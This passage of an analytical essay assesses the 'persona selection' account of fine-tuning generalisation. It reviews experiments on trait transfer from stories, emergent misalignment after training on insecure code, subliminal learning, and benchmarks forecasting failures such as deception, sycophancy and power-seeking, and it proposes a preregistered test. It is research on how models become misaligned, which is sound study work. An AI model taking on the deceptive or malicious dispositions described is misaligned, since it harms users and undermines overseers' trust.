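The researchers also gave the helper preferences that the helper never states. In one set of stories, the helper's fingers pause over the keyboard when a colleague mentions spreadsheets, but the helper then gives friendly, correct advice. In the same set, the helper enjoys giving emotional support, such as comforting someone who has lost a job. Another set reverses the two preferences, and a neutral set shows neither. The researchers removed any story in which either of two judge models found a preference stated outright.

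After training, Kimi had to choose which of two tasks it would prefer. The table gives the average probability of choosing the task named first.

| Training stories | Spreadsheets or emotional support | Logic puzzles or comforting books and films |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 38% |
| Neutral | 43% | 36% |
| Helper likes spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| Helper dislikes spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

The stories never mentioned logic puzzles, so the model generalised from one kind of analytical work to another. In a similar experiment with Latin and botany, models whose helper liked Latin chose Ancient Greek over zoology 84% of the time, compared with 28% for models whose helper disliked Latin.

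This comes close to supporting the persona-selection account, since the model seems to have inferred a disposition from its outward signs and then acted on it in a new way. But the model may have learned that spreadsheets are unpleasant without learning which character dislikes them. Stories in which the person asking for help recoils from spreadsheets and the helper enjoys them would distinguish these possibilities. If the Assistant then chose spreadsheets, it would have to be following the helper's preference.

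### Which characters the Assistant copies

*Story Imprinting* applies this kind of contrast to tracer traits. The researchers trained each model on 4,000 stories about a polite, helpful character and 4,000 about a rival, such as a dismissive one. When told not to do something, the helpful character mentioned bees and the rival mentioned crows. The researchers also trained models with the animals swapped, in case one animal was easier to learn.

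The Assistant used the helpful character's tracer more often than the rival's with all five rivals. The researchers call this the affinity effect. The difference was largest when the rival was dismissive, with the Assistant using the helpful character's animal in about 50% of conversations and the rival's in about 10%. It was smallest when the rival was a polite person seeking help, at about 30% and 20%. The effect also appeared with a different cue and different tracers, when the characters responded to rudeness by talking like a pirate or like Shakespeare.

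When the researchers told the Assistant to be dismissive or sarcastic, it switched to the matching character's tracer. So the model had learned both habits and linked them to different kinds of people. Instructions to act as a saboteur or as an equal had weaker effects and mostly just suppressed the helpful character's tracer.

The researchers then varied, step by step, how closely the Assistant resembled a rival character. One rival was helpful but sarcastic, wrote in numbered lists and ended every reply with a sentence in French. As the instructions gave the Assistant more of these features, it used that character's tracer more and the ordinary helper's less, whichever feature was added first.

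The effect also appears without ordinary post-training. The researchers trained DeepSeek-V3.1 Base, which has no built-in Assistant, on the stories as plain text, then used a prompt to set up either a helpful AI or an irritable man called Fred. The helpful AI favoured the helpful character's tracer over every rival, while Fred favoured the dismissive and sarcastic characters' tracers.

#### Does this conflict with persona selection?

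The researchers say their results complicate the persona selection model. Stories about other people give no direct evidence about the Assistant, and no character from pretraining is likely to talk about crows when told not to do something.

They are right about the account's prediction rule. Under that rule, we ask what sort of character would answer a request for a story with one about Nora and her bees, and the answer is a competent storyteller. This gives no reason to expect the storyteller to talk about bees when a user forbids something.

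The formula for strict conditioning shows where the difference lies. If $x$ is the conversation so far and $h$ is a possible character for the Assistant, then

$$P(\text{bees} \mid x) = \sum_h P(h \mid x)\,P(\text{bees} \mid x, h)$$

Selection changes $P(h \mid x)$, the weight on each character. The stories seem to change $P(\text{bees} \mid x, h)$, the probability that a character of a given kind talks about bees. After being trained on them, the model predicts that helpful people will talk about bees in certain situations, and the Assistant counts as a helpful person. Fine-tuning can therefore change the Assistant's behavior without changing the weight on each character.

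A defender could extend the account by saying that evidence about people like the Assistant is also evidence about the Assistant. This extension is reasonable and fits the claim that a model represents the Assistant in much the same way as its other characters. It predicts the affinity effect, including the switch when the Assistant is told to be dismissive. But it replaces a rule about who would write the training data with one about who the data describe.

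Even the extended account doesn't easily explain some of the rates. The Assistant used the help-seeker's tracer in about 20% of conversations, although it was giving help. If it were playing one character or the other, this figure should have been near zero. The researchers' own explanation accounts for partial resemblance more easily. They suggest that the model's internal state after the cue in a chat resembles its state after the cue in a story, and that the more alike the two states are, the more often the same behaviour follows.

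This explanation resembles Li and colleagues' argument that misalignment depends on how far a question is from the training data. It doesn't require a character, though the characters' conduct evidently affects how similar the states are. But the researchers don't say which layer to examine or how to measure the similarity. Until someone does, we can explain any unexpected result by saying that two states were more or less alike than we thought.

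#### The elite-university result

The researchers' method of judging resemblance matters most in their final experiment. They wrote stories in which the helper owned objects, such as a mug or sweatshirt, with a blank for a university's name. They then filled in either an elite university, such as Yale, or a less prestigious one, such as Wichita State. When someone was confused, helpers from one group of universities talked about otters and helpers from the other talked about octopuses. Because the researchers added the names last and also swapped the animals, nothing else in the stories differed systematically between the groups.

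GPT-4.1 adopted the elite helpers' tracer in 49.6% of conversations and the other helpers' in 21.7%. The researchers infer that the model represents the Assistant as more similar to people from elite universities.

The gap had the same direction in six variations, but its size differed. With more narration around the dialogue, it grew from 22 to 28 percentage points for otters and octopuses but shrank from 25 to 3 for dolphins and elephants. In Kimi, one set of training settings produced rates of 44.7% and 13.0%, while another, with a higher learning rate and larger batches, produced 26.5% and 23.3%.

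Helpers' opinions seemed to transfer too. In another set of stories, helpers argued either for protecting future generations or for helping people alive today.

| Training stories | Answers favouring the future | Probability of choosing a future-focused charity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2% | 16.3% |
| Elite helpers favour the future | 54.8% | 71.8% |
| University unrelated to opinion | 27.5% | 69.2% |
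| Elite helpers favour the present | 21.1% | 44.8% |

Both measures moved towards the elite helpers' opinion. But training on stories in which the university told the model nothing about a helper's opinion raised the charity figure by 53 percentage points. This increase is about twice the difference between the two elite conditions, and neither resemblance nor prestige explains it.

The interpretation is also partly circular. In the earlier experiments, we could tell without fine-tuning that the Assistant is more helpful than dismissive. Here, the main evidence that it resembles a Yale graduate is that it copied Yale graduates. If it had copied people from Wichita State, by the same reasoning we would have concluded that it resembles them, perhaps because they seem more down to earth.

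Fred's results have a similar problem, because either outcome would have been easy to explain. He favoured the helpful character's tracer over the friendly equal's, which could be because he is more like the helper, since people come to him with questions. If he had favoured the friendly equal's tracer, that could have been explained just as easily by the prompt, which describes him as a friend.

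The researchers give a little independent evidence about universities, noting that ChatGPT often says "MIT" when asked where it would have studied. A better test would be to score how closely the Assistant resembles each character before training on any stories, either by asking the original model to rate the resemblance or by comparing activations, and then use those scores to predict which tracer will win.

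The Assistant might also have treated elite helpers as more reliable sources. Berglund and colleagues found that a model could learn to recall the claims of whichever news source had proved more accurate, but their training data showed which source was right. *Story Imprinting* doubts this explanation because Slocum and colleagues (2025) found that a source's credibility had little effect on what models came to believe. It also notes that Slocum's training documents all discussed a single claim, so the finding may not apply when two groups disagree.

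### A character installed during pretraining

All of these experiments add a character to a model after pretraining. With Synthetic Persona Pretraining, Minder and colleagues instead introduce one from the start. They wrote a constitution, a list of principles for the Assistant, and had a language model write short comments on about 10% of the pretraining documents. In each comment, a speaker with those principles reacts to the preceding text in the first person and may cite an article of the constitution. The comments made up 0.55% of the training text.

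The researchers trained models with 3 billion parameters and gave them all the same post-training. Some models saw the comments throughout pretraining, some only near the end, and some never. On moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted, the models that saw the comments throughout chose the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than models that never saw them and 19 points less often than those that saw them late. They also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among their values, while the others favoured learning and creativity. In smaller models with less training, the advantages on the dilemmas were only about 2 and 4 points.

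Minder's team also used the constitution's articles to trace what models learned in pretraining. They removed from post-training every example that cited a given article, then tested whether the model would still cite it. Averaged over five articles, models that had seen the comments throughout pretraining cited the missing article at 21% of their usual rate, while models that had never seen the comments never cited it. The first group had therefore carried something specific from pretraining into the Assistant's replies. But the remaining post-training examples still cited other articles, so post-training had taught the models to cite articles in general.

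Minder and colleagues see their results as support for the persona selection model. In their view, post-training determines which character the Assistant becomes but can't give it values that the model didn't learn in pretraining. Two findings fit this well. The advantage on the dilemmas appeared only if the replies in post-training sounded like the speaker from pretraining, as one would expect if post-training had to connect the two. And in the smaller models, third-person comments did little to improve obedience to the constitution, which suggests that it matters who is speaking. But first-person comments also did little when the researchers stopped training the model on the documents around them, so the speaker isn't the only thing that matters.

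The effect of timing is harder to explain. The models that saw the comments late learned from the same comments, so they had the same character to select. If training were strict conditioning, the order of the evidence would make no difference. Some feature of how networks learn must explain why early comments changed the model's values and late ones didn't, but the persona account doesn't include it. The conclusion that post-training can't install new values is also too strong, because these models had only one round of supervised post-training and no reinforcement learning.

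Tice and colleagues (2026) changed how AI was portrayed in the pretraining text. According to Marks and colleagues, adding descriptions of badly behaved AI systems made the finished Assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved ones made it behave better. Marks and colleagues would predict this direction, since they think the Assistant draws on the AI characters the model has read about. But the model could also have learned from such text that good or bad behaviour is more common in general. In preliminary experiments for *Story Imprinting*, stories about AI characters did not influence the Assistant significantly more than stories about humans did, which is some evidence that being an AI isn't what makes a character influential.

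### How far these results extend

The text in these experiments is much more uniform than what models are normally trained on. In the university stories, half of the helpers talk about an animal, always in response to the same cue, and the average story mentions the university about five times. Ordinary fiction does not repeat a habit this consistently. Such repetition can matter a great deal, since the facts in the Pangolin experiment had almost no effect until the researchers supplied hundreds of paraphrases.

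In *Story Imprinting*, simple habits survived when the researchers mixed in ordinary chat data. But the tracers transferred much more weakly when the researchers trained the base model on stories about rival characters mixed with text closer to pretraining data. A character who appears occasionally in a very large body of text may therefore have less influence than these experiments suggest.

Most of the tests also measure a trait that appears in the training text. Emergent misalignment is puzzling because the model does things that don't appear in its training data. The tests involving Hitler's politics and the shift from spreadsheets to logic puzzles measure this kind of behavior, but those involving bees, crows and German don't. An experiment could test for it by first teaching a model about a character with both a narrow habit and a tracer, then fine-tuning the model on the habit alone.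 If the tracer also appeared, the model would have had to get it from what it knew about the character.

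## Forecasts made before training

Someone who teaches a model a character with a tracer trait can write down the expected result before fine-tuning begins. Hardly anyone made such predictions for the results that made persona explanations popular. Researchers have since begun to forecast the effects of fine-tuning systematically, and some of their forecasts are fairly accurate. But a forecast can be accurate without relying on the idea of a character, so we also have to ask whether that idea contributed.

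### Who predicted what

| Date | Publication or result | Did anyone forecast it? |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Andreas and janus publish early versions of the persona idea | – |
| February 2025 | Insecure code makes GPT-4o broadly misaligned | No forecast known, and researchers surveyed beforehand did not expect it |
| June 2025 | OpenAI reports the same effect from bad advice in other fields | An easy extrapolation from February, but no dated forecast known |
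| July 2025 | Models pass on preferences through lists of numbers | None known, and the informal persona rule gives no prediction |
| October 2025 | Inoculation prompting reduces emergent misalignment | The educational control had already pointed to it |
| December 2025 | Archaic bird names bring out the 19th century, and biographical answers bring out Hitler | None known |
| February 2026 | Marks and colleagues publish the persona selection model | Their own predictions, such as the one about secret system prompts, are on record, but no direct test seems to have appeared |
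| 2026 | The Assistant copies the habits of helpful characters in stories | None known, and the rule in the persona selection model gave no reason to expect it |

The persona idea came before all of these results, so someone could in principle have used it to predict them. But in his 80,000 Hours interview, Evans said he wasn't aware of any theory or argument that had predicted emergent misalignment. Betley, Tan and colleagues called the result surprising when they announced it and wrote that they did not fully understand it. In a talk two months later, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Evans suggested an explanation that doesn't require a persona, namely that training pushes the model to be malicious when writing code but doesn't push it to stay aligned elsewhere.

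Betley's team also surveyed researchers who did not yet know the result. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a preregistered survey in which experts failed to predict emergent misalignment. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that the responses showed the result was highly unexpected. Evans calls it "a little survey", so it may be weak evidence of what the field as a whole expected.

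The survey is still useful because people's memories changed quickly. According to *On Emergent Misalignment*, some people on Twitter responded to the announcement by saying everyone had expected the result. One of them argued that a model trained to undermine human interests in one field would naturally do so in others. Evans replied that the researchers in the survey had not expected it.

This is a problem for both persona explanations and rival explanations. The view that bad training data makes models bad in general seems just as obvious in hindsight, and the researchers in the survey evidently didn't use it to predict the result either. The expectation that training generalises in strange ways also fits the result, but it would have fit equally well if the model had become obsessed with some obscure moral principle.

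A survey measures what people expect, which may differ from what a theory implies. A careful reader of the 2022 work might have predicted a malicious Assistant if shown the insecure code. We can't find out now, because any such reader has probably heard the result.

### Measuring a persona before training

Persona directions offer a way to make forecasts that don't depend on anyone's memory. The method comes from *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen, Arditi and colleagues. Researchers first extract a direction for a trait such as evil, then measure how much further along it the training answers lie than the answers the model would have given itself. This quantity is the projection difference:

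$$\Delta P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(a(x_i, y_i) - a(x_i, y_i')\bigr)\cdot \hat{v}$$

Here $y_i$ is the training answer to prompt $x_i$, and $y_i'$ is the untrained model's own answer. The function $a$ gives the model's average activation over an answer, and $\hat{v}$ is the persona direction scaled to length one. In this invented example, the direction represents evil:

| Prompt | Training answer | Model's own answer | Difference |
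|---|---|---|---|
| How should I treat a burn? | 4 | −1 | 5 |
| How much weight can I safely lift? | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| How does the murderer in this novel hide the body? | 6 | 5 | 1 |

The projection difference is 3, the average of the last column. The third training answer has the highest score, but mostly because of its subject, since the model's own answer scores nearly as high. Subtracting the score of the model's answer removes most of that effect.

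If the same data gave a projection difference of only 0.2 for flattery, the forecast would be that the model becomes more evil but hardly more flattering. That forecast would be wrong if flattery increased most. Choosing the trait and the measurement before training answers one of the critics' main complaints, but not the objection that a direction labelled "evil" may represent harmful content instead of a harmful speaker.

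#### Comparing one trait with another

Persona directions can also help forecast which other traits will change when developers train one. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, tested this on 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. They trained separate copies of four base models on each of 49 values, using either example replies or pairs of better and worse replies. They then placed each copy in situations where two values conflicted and measured how its support for all 66 values had changed.

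They forecast the changes by assuming that training on one value would increase support for similar values, and they measured similarity in several ways. Similarity between written descriptions of the values had a rank correlation of just 0.05 with the actual changes. The best forecasts, which used activations, reached 0.45, far below the maximum of about 0.89 for any method that gives each pair of values a single similarity score.

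Forecasts based on the written descriptions were poor, but this isn't a fair test of the persona rule. A program compared the wording of the descriptions, whereas applying the rule means working out what sort of person would hold a value and what else that person would do. When Liu and colleagues gave the program examples of how someone with each value would respond, its forecasts improved substantially. Examples of behaviour evidently contain information about related traits that a one-line description lacks.

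In a further experiment, the researchers trained Qwen-3-8B on 64 different sets of six values, then inserted a reply that violated those values and tested how well each copy kept to them afterwards. Copies kept to their values better when those values had more similar persona directions (a correlation of 0.43). Similarity between the values' written descriptions didn't significantly predict how well they did. A persona explanation is that six compatible values form a more stable character. But training on six similar values also gives the model more practice at roughly the same thing, which could make its behaviour more robust without any character.

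#### Effects that run in one direction

The strict version of the persona account makes a prediction about such pairs. Suppose that training on trait $A$ tells the model only that the speaker has that trait. Probability theory then requires that

$$\frac{P(B \mid A)}{P(B)} = \frac{P(A \mid B)}{P(A)}$$

If thorough people are more likely than others to admit uncertainty, then people who admit uncertainty are also more likely to be thorough. Training a model on either trait should therefore move the other in the same direction.

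Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how steering three open models towards one behaviour affected 66 others. They found that steering towards one behaviour often increased a second, while steering towards the second reduced the first. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Where both effects in a pair were statistically significant, they had opposite signs in 18–26% of cases.

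Steering isn't training, so this doesn't refute the strict account. Liu and colleagues' ceiling of 0.89 allows a rough check for fine-tuning. It comes from comparing their table of effects with a version that replaces the two effects for each pair of values with their average. If the two effects have correlation $\rho$, this comparison should give about $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$, so 0.89 implies that $\rho$ is about 0.58. The two effects of fine-tuning therefore tend to agree, though by no means always, and measurement noise may explain some of the disagreement. But any account on which training spreads to similar traits also predicts this agreement.

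Ong and colleagues also tried to forecast the side effects of steering. Similarity between the behaviours' descriptions correlated with the measured effects at only 0.07 to 0.10, and similarity between their steering directions at 0.14 to 0.28. A third method used only text from the unsteered model to estimate how steering at one layer would affect later layers. Its predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.27 to 0.39, and the predicted sign was correct for 68–78% of the tenth of effects it predicted to be strongest.

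About 64% of the variation in side effects followed a single pattern, from elaborate answers to terse ones, which is more a difference in style than in values. A researcher who knew only that steering had made a model "more expert" and "more explanatory" might describe a professorial persona, when the model had mainly become more elaborate in its answers.

### Five thousand forecasts

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to predict the effects of fine-tuning. Its benchmark has over 5,000 questions covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception, sycophancy and power-seeking. Each question asks for the probability that fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will make one kind of failure more common.

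Ten of the datasets each show one failure in one field, such as sycophancy in business advice. The researchers kept only examples that a safety reviewer would miss, as judged by another model. Six datasets contain accurate answers to factual questions. The other 16 come from two collections of ordinary post-training data, and in some of these, bad examples make up 10%, 25% or 50% of the dataset.

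To test for each failure, the researchers gave each model 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned option, and sampled 20 answers per question. They counted a failure only if the model chose the misaligned option significantly more often than before fine-tuning and the increase exceeded the drift that harmless fine-tuning caused in the same model. A forecaster therefore gets no credit for predicting general damage from any fine-tuning.

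The main test used the five most capable models and datasets that weren't used to fit the forecaster. It had 426 questions, and the failure appeared in 95 of them. The researchers scored forecasts by AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5. AUROC is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a random case where the failure appeared than to a random case where it didn't.

| Forecaster | AUROC |
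|---|---|
| The model that is about to undergo fine-tuning | 0.45 |
| 17 frontier models, prompted directly | 0.48–0.65 |
| An open model trained on past outcomes | 0.68 |
| Three frontier models, shown how weaker models changed after the same training | 0.72–0.76 |
| Four signals combined by a formula | 0.80 |

The frontier models did poorly even though they were given 100 of the training examples, which is much the same material that anyone applying the persona rule would look at. But the prompt didn't include an instruction to imagine who had written the examples, so we don't know whether that would have helped.

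The four-signal forecaster had a balanced accuracy of 69.7%, which is the accuracy it would have if the failure appeared in half of the cases. Its average squared error (the Brier score) was 0.134. Failures appeared in 22% of cases, and giving that probability every time would have scored about 0.173, so the forecaster was a clear but modest improvement.

#### How it works

GPT-5 first samples 100 to 200 of a dataset's 1,000 examples and writes a short report on any bad behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Pro then reads the report with some of the examples and rates how coherently and deliberately the data push towards each failure. The forecaster combines four numbers:

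- $\alpha$, how often this failure appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs
- $\gamma$, the rating for this failure
- $B$, the dataset's highest rating for any of the failures
- $b$, how often the model chose the misaligned option before fine-tuning

With each number expressed in standard deviations from its average, the forecast probability $p$ comes from

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -1.97 + 0.96\,\alpha - 0.50\,\gamma + 2.40\,B - 0.19\,b$$

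$p$ is about 12% if all four are average, and about 48% if the two ratings, $\gamma$ and $B$, are both one standard deviation above average.

$B$, the dataset's strongest corrupting push, has by far the largest weight. Chen and colleagues included it because earlier work had suggested that emergent misalignment comes from a broadly misaligned persona rather than from a match between training and test topics. If so, a dataset that pushes hard towards any one failure should also cause others. $B$ did correlate at 0.79 with the number of failures a dataset caused.

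### Personas or general badness?

The apparent success of this forecast doesn't specifically support the persona idea, because $B$ contains no information about which character the data suggest. A confidence trickster and a sadist could produce the same $B$, and a forecaster who believed only in general badness would also have good reason to use it.

The ratings also barely distinguish one failure from another. The correlation between $\gamma$ and $B$ was 0.97, so a dataset with a high rating for one failure usually had a high rating for the rest. When the researchers refitted the formula without $B$, its AUROC rose slightly, from 0.797 to 0.809, because $\gamma$ could take $B$'s place. (These figures come from a version fitted to slightly less data.) The large weight on $B$ therefore doesn't show that breadth matters more than the push towards a particular failure.

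The forecaster's gain from reading the training data at all is more informative. Chen and colleagues compared forecasts with and without the two ratings. They also calculated AUROC separately within each failure and within each dataset. The first tests whether a forecaster can tell which datasets will cause a given failure, and the second tests whether it can distinguish cases where a failure appears from cases where it doesn't in a given dataset.

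| Signals used | Overall | Within one failure | Within one dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| How common the failure is ($\alpha$) | 0.713 | 0.500 | 0.824 |
| $\alpha$ and the model's earlier rate ($b$) | 0.736 | 0.700 | 0.841 |
| All four | 0.797 | 0.792 | 0.841 |

Reading the data helped the forecaster judge which datasets were dangerous, but it didn't help at all in predicting where a given dataset would cause failures. The forecaster predicted this just as well without reading the data, by assuming that the usual failures would be common again. A persona explanation should be most useful for this kind of prediction, since different characters have different faults.

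The datasets did differ in their effects. In GPT-4.1, each of the ten datasets built around one failure increased that failure most, which fits the varied profiles that Domingues and colleagues found. The forecaster may have missed these differences because its ratings were too crude, or because the benchmark records only whether a failure appeared, not how large it was.

The result is compatible with a persona explanation but gives no reason to prefer it to an explanation based on general badness. Gemini also rated how far each dataset taught "a coherent misaligned *character*", but the forecaster didn't use that score. Even then, the score would have shown only that a dataset taught some bad character, without distinguishing a liar from a bully. Like the benchmark from Domingues's team, this one measures only faults, not neutral traits.

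One idea in the coherence rating fits the persona account better, namely whether the bad behaviour seems competent and intentional or more like random mistakes. The persona account predicts that deliberate harm will spread further than error, because it reveals more about the speaker's values. To test this, researchers would need datasets that are equally harmful but differ in apparent intent, because data with a high coherence rating in this benchmark may just contain more harm.

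### Forecasts without a character

Other methods forecast unexpected effects of fine-tuning without referring to a character. For example, in *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) average a model's activations over the training examples, add a multiple of that average to the activations of the untrained model, and ask it the test questions. This doesn't require anyone to choose a trait direction or interpret the data.

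They tested this on subliminal learning. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B gave each answer when asked for its favourite animal, leader or place.

| Answer | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecast got the direction of change right for three of the four answers, but greatly underestimated the change for Reagan. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o as a judge detected anything in the data.

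Wang and colleagues tried different strengths for the added activations and reported the best result as their prediction. Choosing the strength this way required knowing the outcome, so these were not quite forecasts. The method also gave a forecast of about 45% unsafe answers for both secure and insecure code. After training, the actual rates were 47.9% for secure code and 45.4% for insecure code, so this experiment did not reproduce the contrast that persona explanations aim to explain.

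Several other teams forecast from features of the data or from training updates. Chen and colleagues report that *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bergen and colleagues, 2026) uses probes and sparse autoencoders to predict which behaviours post-training will produce, and then adjusts the training. Liu and colleagues describe related work in which Movva and colleagues use sparse autoencoders to extract features from post-training data, and Sun and colleagues predict how particular datasets will affect a model's values. The distance measure used by Li's team and the first-step calculation in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* also don't depend on the idea of a character.

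Some of these methods may detect a persona without identifying it as one. If a dataset makes a model represent a malicious speaker, the model's average activations on that dataset will probably reflect this. But they will also reflect the subject, the format and anything else the examples have in common, so we can't tell from a good forecast which of these mattered.

#### Removing the supposed cause

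Changing the data is a better test of whether a forecaster has identified a cause. If certain examples are responsible for an effect, removing them should reduce it more than removing other examples would. Chen and colleagues tried this on 1,000 ordinary conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset. A classifier guided by their forecasts removed 244 conversations, and for comparison the researchers removed 244 at random from another copy. The table shows the average increase in misaligned choices after fine-tuning, in percentage points.

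| Model | Nothing removed | Flagged examples removed | Random examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

Removing the flagged examples worked better than random removal in two models but worse in GPT-4.1. In open-ended conversations with GPT-4.1, filtering the ordinary data had no clear benefit over leaving it alone. The effects were all small, perhaps because ordinary conversations contain little that could cause harm. When the researchers replaced 100 conversations with sycophantic business advice, filtering reduced the increase by 26% in Qwen and 59% in Nemotron.

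Where filtering worked, it showed only that the flagged examples mattered. Those examples could have taught the model a sycophantic character, or only a habit of praising whatever the user proposes. To attribute the effect to the character, researchers would need a forecast that becomes less accurate when they replace the named character with a general score for how bad the data are, and none of these studies made that comparison.

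## A test that would separate the accounts

An experiment can show the value of a persona-based prediction only if the rival accounts predict a different result. This table compares what the simplest version of each account predicts in four situations.

| Account | Same replies, different implied speaker | Neutral traits of the implied character | Prompts far from the training data | Fixed amount of bad data spread over more fields |
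|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona selection | Harm spreads further if the replies suggest a worse character | They change to match the character | The character's traits still appear, but no prediction of how often | Harm spreads further |
| Single badness feature | No prediction | No change | Harmful traits rise in the same proportions as elsewhere | No prediction |
| Similarity to training data | Harm appears mostly on prompts that resemble the training requests | No prediction | The effect fades | More kinds of prompt are affected |
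| Optimisation by-product | Less harm if the request already made the reply likely | Some may change, depending on which features overlap | No prediction | No more harm than the separate fields add up to |

Several of these situations would not separate the accounts well. Persona selection and the by-product account both predict that fine-tuning on insecure code does less damage when the user asked for insecure code. Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* treats the effect of spreading the data over more fields as a point where the two accounts disagree, but the view that general misalignment is easier to learn makes the same prediction as persona selection. The extra effect of mixing four fields was also less than a third of the minimum Nadaf had set before the run, and of three two-field mixtures, only finance with sports showed any extra effect.

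Researchers can already make good forecasts for distant prompts without invoking a persona. Mukherjee and colleagues fitted their line to four models and used it to predict how often a fifth would misbehave outside the training field. In the median case, the predictions explained 94% of the variation for sycophancy and 67% for unsafe advice. A persona forecast of the same behaviour would have to be more accurate. But their line doesn't predict which other traits will appear, so neutral traits are the best test of persona selection.

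### Teaching a model invented characters

Invented characters with arbitrary habits, none of them good or bad, work better for this test than familiar ones. Familiar characters' traits are already linked in the pretraining text, so if a model trained to be cruel also became boastful, those links could explain the result under every account.

In the first stage, they would train a model on several thousand short documents about people such as these:

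- Orla ends every answer with a question about clocks, prefers ferries to trains and compares things to cooking.
- Piet, who always appears in the same documents as Orla, quotes proverbs and favours the colour green.
- Lena, who never appears with either of them, lists items alphabetically and recommends wool.

All three would be equally helpful. The documents would describe the habits without giving examples, in an order that placed Orla's habits no closer to each other than to Piet's.

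In the second stage, the researchers would fine-tune the model on ordinary, helpful replies that end with a question about clocks but contain no names and none of the other habits. They would then measure the other six habits in unrelated conversations and compare the model with a copy that went through the same first stage but was then fine-tuned on the same replies without the clock questions. This control matters because *Story Imprinting* found that an Assistant can pick up tracer traits from stories alone.

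The researchers would repeat the experiment many times, assigning the habits to different characters each time. In the next run, Orla might quote proverbs and Piet might prefer ferries. If the model linked clocks with ferries for some unrelated reason, its preference for ferries would rise in every run, whichever character preferred them. Only someone who knew which habits were bundled together in each run could predict which ones would become more common.

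Persona selection predicts that Orla's other habits will rise more than Piet's or Lena's. The account based on a single badness feature predicts no change, because nothing in the training data is bad. Similarity to the training data might predict where the clock questions appear, but not which other habits appear with them. On the by-product account, some habits may rise, but they should be mostly the same habits regardless of how the researchers assign them to the characters.

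The test includes Piet to check a further possibility, that the model learns only which habits appear in the same documents. If so, his habits should increase as much as Orla's.

A finding that Orla's habits rise no more than Piet's would therefore refute persona selection, provided the model has learned the clock habit and can play Orla when asked. "No more" needs to be defined in advance, for example as a 95% confidence interval for the average difference that lies entirely below five percentage points. An interval from −5 to 15 points would be inconclusive.

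A defender could object that an ordinary Assistant who is fond of clocks fits the second-stage data as well as Orla does. It does, but a decent assistant who happens to write insecure code fits the insecure-code data equally well, and Evans considers that character too strange to matter. An Assistant obsessed with clocks is also strange, whereas the first stage has made Orla familiar. A defender who still thinks Orla's starting weight is too low should forecast a small effect before the experiment.

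### Experiments that come close

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) ran the closest existing experiment in *Out-of-Context Abduction*. They trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers about each of three invented chatbots. Two, Pangolin and Albatross, came from the earlier experiment by Berglund's team. The third, Axolotl, uses words that begin with vowels. The training text described the chatbots' habits without demonstrating them.

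The researchers then trained the models on Axolotl's habit in seven rounds, each with a higher share of words beginning with a vowel, and never mentioned its name. After four rounds, half of the words in GPT-4o's answers began with a vowel. A copy that had not been given the descriptions needed all seven rounds to reach that level. From the third round on, GPT-4o also called itself Axolotl more often than either of the other names. The descriptions did not help GPT-4o mini.

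So GPT-4o could connect an unlabelled habit with a character it had read about. But each chatbot had only one habit, so training on that habit could bring out nothing else about the chatbot except its name. Tan and colleagues also trained a model in two stages, with the names Alice and Bob, but they used the names to limit what the model learned, not to test whether learning one habit produced others. No published experiment seems to have taught a model bundles of neutral traits and then trained it on just one trait from a bundle.

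### Collecting the forecasts

A persona forecast needs numbers, and they should come from people who can't know the result. The researchers could proceed as follows:

1. Run a small pilot with bundles they will not use again. This fixes the measures and gives a base rate, which is how often any untrained habit rises.
2. Recruit forecasters who haven't seen the pilot, including some who defend persona selection and some who doubt it.
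3. Show them the character descriptions and a sample of the second-stage data. Ask each person separately for the probability that each habit will rise by at least ten percentage points more than in the control, and take the median.
4. Ask a different group the same questions without showing them the descriptions. If this group does as well, knowing the characters has not helped.
5. Write down a forecast for each rival account. An account that predicts nothing about a habit gets the base rate.
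6. Publish the forecasts, the analysis code and the rule for deciding between the accounts, with a date, before the second stage begins.

The by-product forecast would use feature overlaps measured before the model reads about the characters, because reading about Orla may itself make the features for her habits overlap. If so, overlaps measured afterwards would carry much the same information as her description, and the two forecasts would no longer be distinct.

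### Scoring them

For this test, the Brier score would be

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the forecast probability that habit $i$ will rise, and $o_i$ is 1 if it rises and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. All the numbers in this example are invented and represent a single run.

| Habit (character) | Did it rise? | Persona | Same documents | Feature overlap | Base rate |
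|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers ferries (Orla) | Yes | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Cooking comparisons (Orla) | Yes | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Quotes proverbs (Piet) | Yes | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Favours green (Piet) | No | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Alphabetical lists (Lena) | No | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Recommends wool (Lena) | No | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| **Brier score** | | **0.147** | **0.143** | **0.272** | **0.313** |

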